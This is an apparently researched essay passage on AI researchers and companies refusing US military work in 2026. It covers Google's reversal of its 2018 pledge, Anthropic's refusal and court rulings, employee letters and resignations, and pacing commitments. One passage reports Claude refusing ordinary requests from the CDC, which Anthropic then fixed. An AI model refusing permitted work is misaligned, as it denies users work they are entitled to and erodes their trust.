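Google staff won a clear victory in 2018 over the company's work on Project Maven, a Defense Department program that used AI to improve drone strikes. Several employees quit and thousands signed a petition. Google did not renew the contract and promised not to work on AI for weapons or surveillance, according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026).

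In the same year, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and kill people without a human decision. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, also signed. The signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of such weapons, as quoted in Alex Turner's newsletter. Hassabis and Dean made the promise personally, so later management could not withdraw it for them as it could the company's policy.

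Google deleted the promise about weapons from its AI Principles in 2025, about seven years after making it. The year before, some 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 percent of the staff, had asked the company to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. The commentary *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* claims that Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google on the condition that nothing like its present military work would happen. If so, the condition did not last even though he set it when he had the most bargaining power.

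### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, kept two restrictions in 2026 under much heavier pressure. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, which are mostly undisputed. The Defense Department used Claude under terms that forbade lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 it told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

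On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its contractors and every other agency, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it.

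Anthropic had not made a pledge like the Göttingen physicists'. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government makes military decisions, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection that a better model could remove. He also thought existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The company would also have struggled to notice a breach, because it could not see directly how the department used Claude. Its restrictions existed only in the contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them.

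The refusal did not keep advanced AI from the military. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he could choose from many suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Fortune (2026) reported that by early May OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to those Google signed. But these suppliers were not perfect substitutes, or the government would have had less reason to keep seeking Claude. Right after the ban, the Defense Department was still negotiating with Anthropic and told it the two sides were "very close". Later, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos, in sensitive work.

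### Speech, refusal and the courts

Two courts have reviewed the government's punishment of Anthropic. On 27 August the California court ruled that the punishment was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The judge found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic and had no real basis for believing that it would sabotage its model. The government's threat to force Anthropic to supply it counted against the government, because the threat implied that the company was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

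On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington decided a separate case the other way, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) says the case involved a different procurement law with a broader definition of risk. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without any hostile intent. It also found that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements.

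If both rulings stand, an American company can criticize the government's plans for AI but may lose defense business for refusing to cooperate with them. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions hinder it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

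Individual researchers have even less protection when they refuse. Whistleblower laws generally protect people who report a danger or a breach of the law, not an engineer who only declines to work on a lawful contract. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers. An engineer's best protection is usually another job, which a well-known AI researcher can find more easily than most people.

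### The letters from rival companies

Employees at Google and OpenAI tried to stop their companies from taking Anthropic's place. In February, nearly 50 people at OpenAI and 175 at Google published a letter asking their leaders to refuse the same two uses, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. They argued that this would work only "if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in The News International's *Google, OpenAI employees call for military AI restrictions*.

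The argument depends on what each company wants. If OpenAI wanted to refuse but feared being the only one, learning that others were refusing should have helped it hold out. If it wanted the contract, a rival's refusal only made the contract more valuable. OpenAI announced its deal on 27 February, the day after Anthropic's public refusal, so knowing where Anthropic stood was not enough to stop it. OpenAI said its contract protected the same limits, but Turner (2026) reports in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

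The letter was a request to managers, and its signers did not promise to stop work if the managers ignored it. The same was true of the April letter in which more than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. About a third signed anonymously, which protected them but meant nobody could hold them to what they had signed. Google made its deal with the Pentagon within days.

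### Turner's attempt to call in the pledges

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to hold senior colleagues to their earlier promises. His account is one-sided, and he warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of other people. But it is the most detailed account of someone inside an AI company asking colleagues to act on a pledge.

Turner judged that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit, but that it might care about losing ten people who were hard to replace, or even one. He chose to focus on Dean. Dean, Google's thirtieth employee, was one of the leaders of its main AI model, Gemini. He had signed the 2018 pledge and had recently said he still supported it. Turner collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean. In March Dean publicly backed Anthropic's lawsuit by signing a court brief. Turner also wanted him to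 use his position to stop Google's own deal, and believes he did not.

Other attempts also failed. Turner wrote 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules for Google to offer the Pentagon. Hassabis referred him to senior policy staff, who never gave him an answer. At a conference in Paris, Turner asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, to speak up for Anthropic. According to Turner, Russell agreed to try if time allowed and his organization promised its members a vote, but neither a statement nor a vote followed. Russell did not work for Google, so fear of an employer can't be the only reason people fail to act on a pledge.

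Turner learned of Google's deal late one night from a group chat. He wrote in Transformer that Google never announced it to the staff. Before resigning, he said publicly that the company had conceded it could not veto how the government used Gemini and had agreed to change its safety filters at the government's request.

Whether Dean and Hassabis broke their pledge by staying is open to argument. On a strict reading, anyone who improves Gemini now supports whatever the military does with it. A more lenient reading would require evidence that the military had used Gemini in an autonomous weapon, which may never become public if the work is classified. For this reason, the employees who wrote to Pichai in April argued that Google could be sure of avoiding such uses only by refusing classified work altogether. A pledge against a particular use is hard to enforce when the signers can't see how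 anyone uses the product. The SDI boycott avoided this problem because its signers pledged to refuse money from a specific source.

Dean left Google in the summer to start a company with colleagues. Pichai tried over several meetings to keep them, according to a later note in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Turner credits Dean with honoring his pledge but acknowledges that nothing public connects the departure with the Pentagon. This seems generous, because Dean stayed about three months after the deal and reportedly left for the fun and freedom of a startup. Pichai's efforts do suggest that Turner was right about how much Google valued Dean. But a valued employee puts pressure on a company only if he says what would make him stay, and Dean is not known to have made the military contract a condition of staying.

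More people left in the autumn. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electrical grids, resigned in October over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she had stopped working the day after the April deal, using sick leave and vacation, and told her colleagues why she was leaving in a letter. The BBC spoke to several other workers who had resigned or were unhappy, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). By publicly giving up their jobs, those who resigned left no doubt that they meant what they said, but there is no sign that they changed the contract.

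### Promises to slow the whole field

Some promises are about how fast companies build more powerful AI, regardless of who uses it. The pressure on these has come mostly from rival companies, not the state. In February 2026, competition led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum. That same week, Anthropic kept another promise at the risk of losing much of its business.

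OpenAI had made a similar exception in 2025. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI is at least candid about the limits of its promise, but the exception means the least careful company can weaken the promises of the others.

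In July 2026, employees of several AI companies asked the United States, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The statement had 1,134 signers on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. None of them promised to refuse any work or to slow down if the government did nothing.

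The letter is better understood as expert advice, like the General Advisory Committee's report of 1949. The signers told officials that AI development might soon become too fast for anyone to control, and they had little to gain by saying so about their own products. The letter also made it public knowledge that employees of competing companies shared this concern. John Schulman, another signer, gave this as a reason for signing and said he wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

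Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) warns that a joint promise by companies to slow development could look like competitors agreeing to restrict output, which antitrust law forbids. Existing exemptions give only partial protection. A company that slows down alone avoids this risk but may lose customers and researchers to its rivals.

Anthropic nevertheless chose to delay on its own in November, when Amodei announced that it would put off the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He called this a substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival were three months behind, six weeks would use up about half the lead. He also asked Congress to give the government the power to halt development of models that are too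 dangerous. Such a law would bind every company in the country, and none could drop it when a competitor caught up.

### Whether researchers are becoming easier to replace

Turner's plan relied on the belief that a few top researchers are hard to replace. AI may be making them easier to replace. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. It also says Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. If these figures are right, a company can get more done with the researchers who stay.

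Suppose a tenth of a company's researchers quit over a military contract. If people lead all the work and everyone contributes equally, output falls by 10 percent. If AI leads 26 percent of the work and that part continues as before, output falls by 7.4 percent. If AI leads 80 percent, output falls by 2 percent. A strike or mass resignation would become less effective as AI's share of the work grew, even if the same number of people took part.

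Anthropic's figures warrant caution. The company made the ratings with its own models, which it sells, so it benefits if people believe the models can do research. People also still supervise the work that Claude leads. If some of those who quit were supervisors, that work would suffer too, and the loss would be larger than 7.4 percent.

Automation could also make the remaining senior researchers more important for a time. A person who directs many AI systems is harder to replace than one who writes code, and fewer such people would have to agree in order to have an effect. Pichai's attempts to keep Dean and his colleagues fit this view. But their departure did not stop work at Google, and in a field with several strong companies a government can turn to another supplier. Even if a researcher is indispensable to his employer, his departure may barely affect the state.

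### What is different from the bomb programs

Most of the physicists in the earlier cases were working toward a weapon that did not yet exist. It could not be built without enough uranium-235 or plutonium, so anyone who slowed the work delayed the weapon. The Pentagon, however, wanted a product that Anthropic had already built and sold. Researchers who left Google in October could withhold their future work, but Google kept the models they had helped to train. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, he could have demanded Claude without the restrictions even if every researcher at Anthropic had wanted to refuse.

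Bomb physicists knew what they were working on unless secrecy kept it from them, whereas AI researchers make general systems that can write software, plan a strike or search private messages. The Göttingen physicists could promise to work on reactors and not on bombs, even though reactors can make plutonium. Liguori had chosen a peaceful problem but still concluded that the kind of AI her company was building would do more harm than good. Someone who wants no part in military AI may have to leave the field's largest companies, which is a far greater sacrifice than turning down one project.

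AI researchers in the United States can quit, publish their reasons and find other work, which Landau could not do under Stalin. As long as refusing openly remains reasonably safe, researchers have much less reason to restrain a program covertly. But the government's treatment of Anthropic may discourage other companies from refusing openly, as Oppenheimer's hearing discouraged scientists.

Telling reluctance from sabotage has also become a problem again. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic fixed the problem, and the California court found no sign that the agency had suspected malice. The appeals court took such refusals as support for treating the company as a risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A refusal can come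 from a safeguard meant for the general public, a flaw in training or a deliberate choice by the model's makers, and an official who sees only the refusal cannot tell which.

Timing matters more for AI researchers than it did for most of the physicists. A physicist who changed his mind halfway through a bomb project could still withhold something the project needed. An AI researcher has the most influence before the company finishes the model and signs a contract. Google's staff had that chance in 2018, when Google had yet to decide whether to renew Project Maven. By October 2026 the Pentagon had signed a contract with Google and had several other companies ready to supply it.
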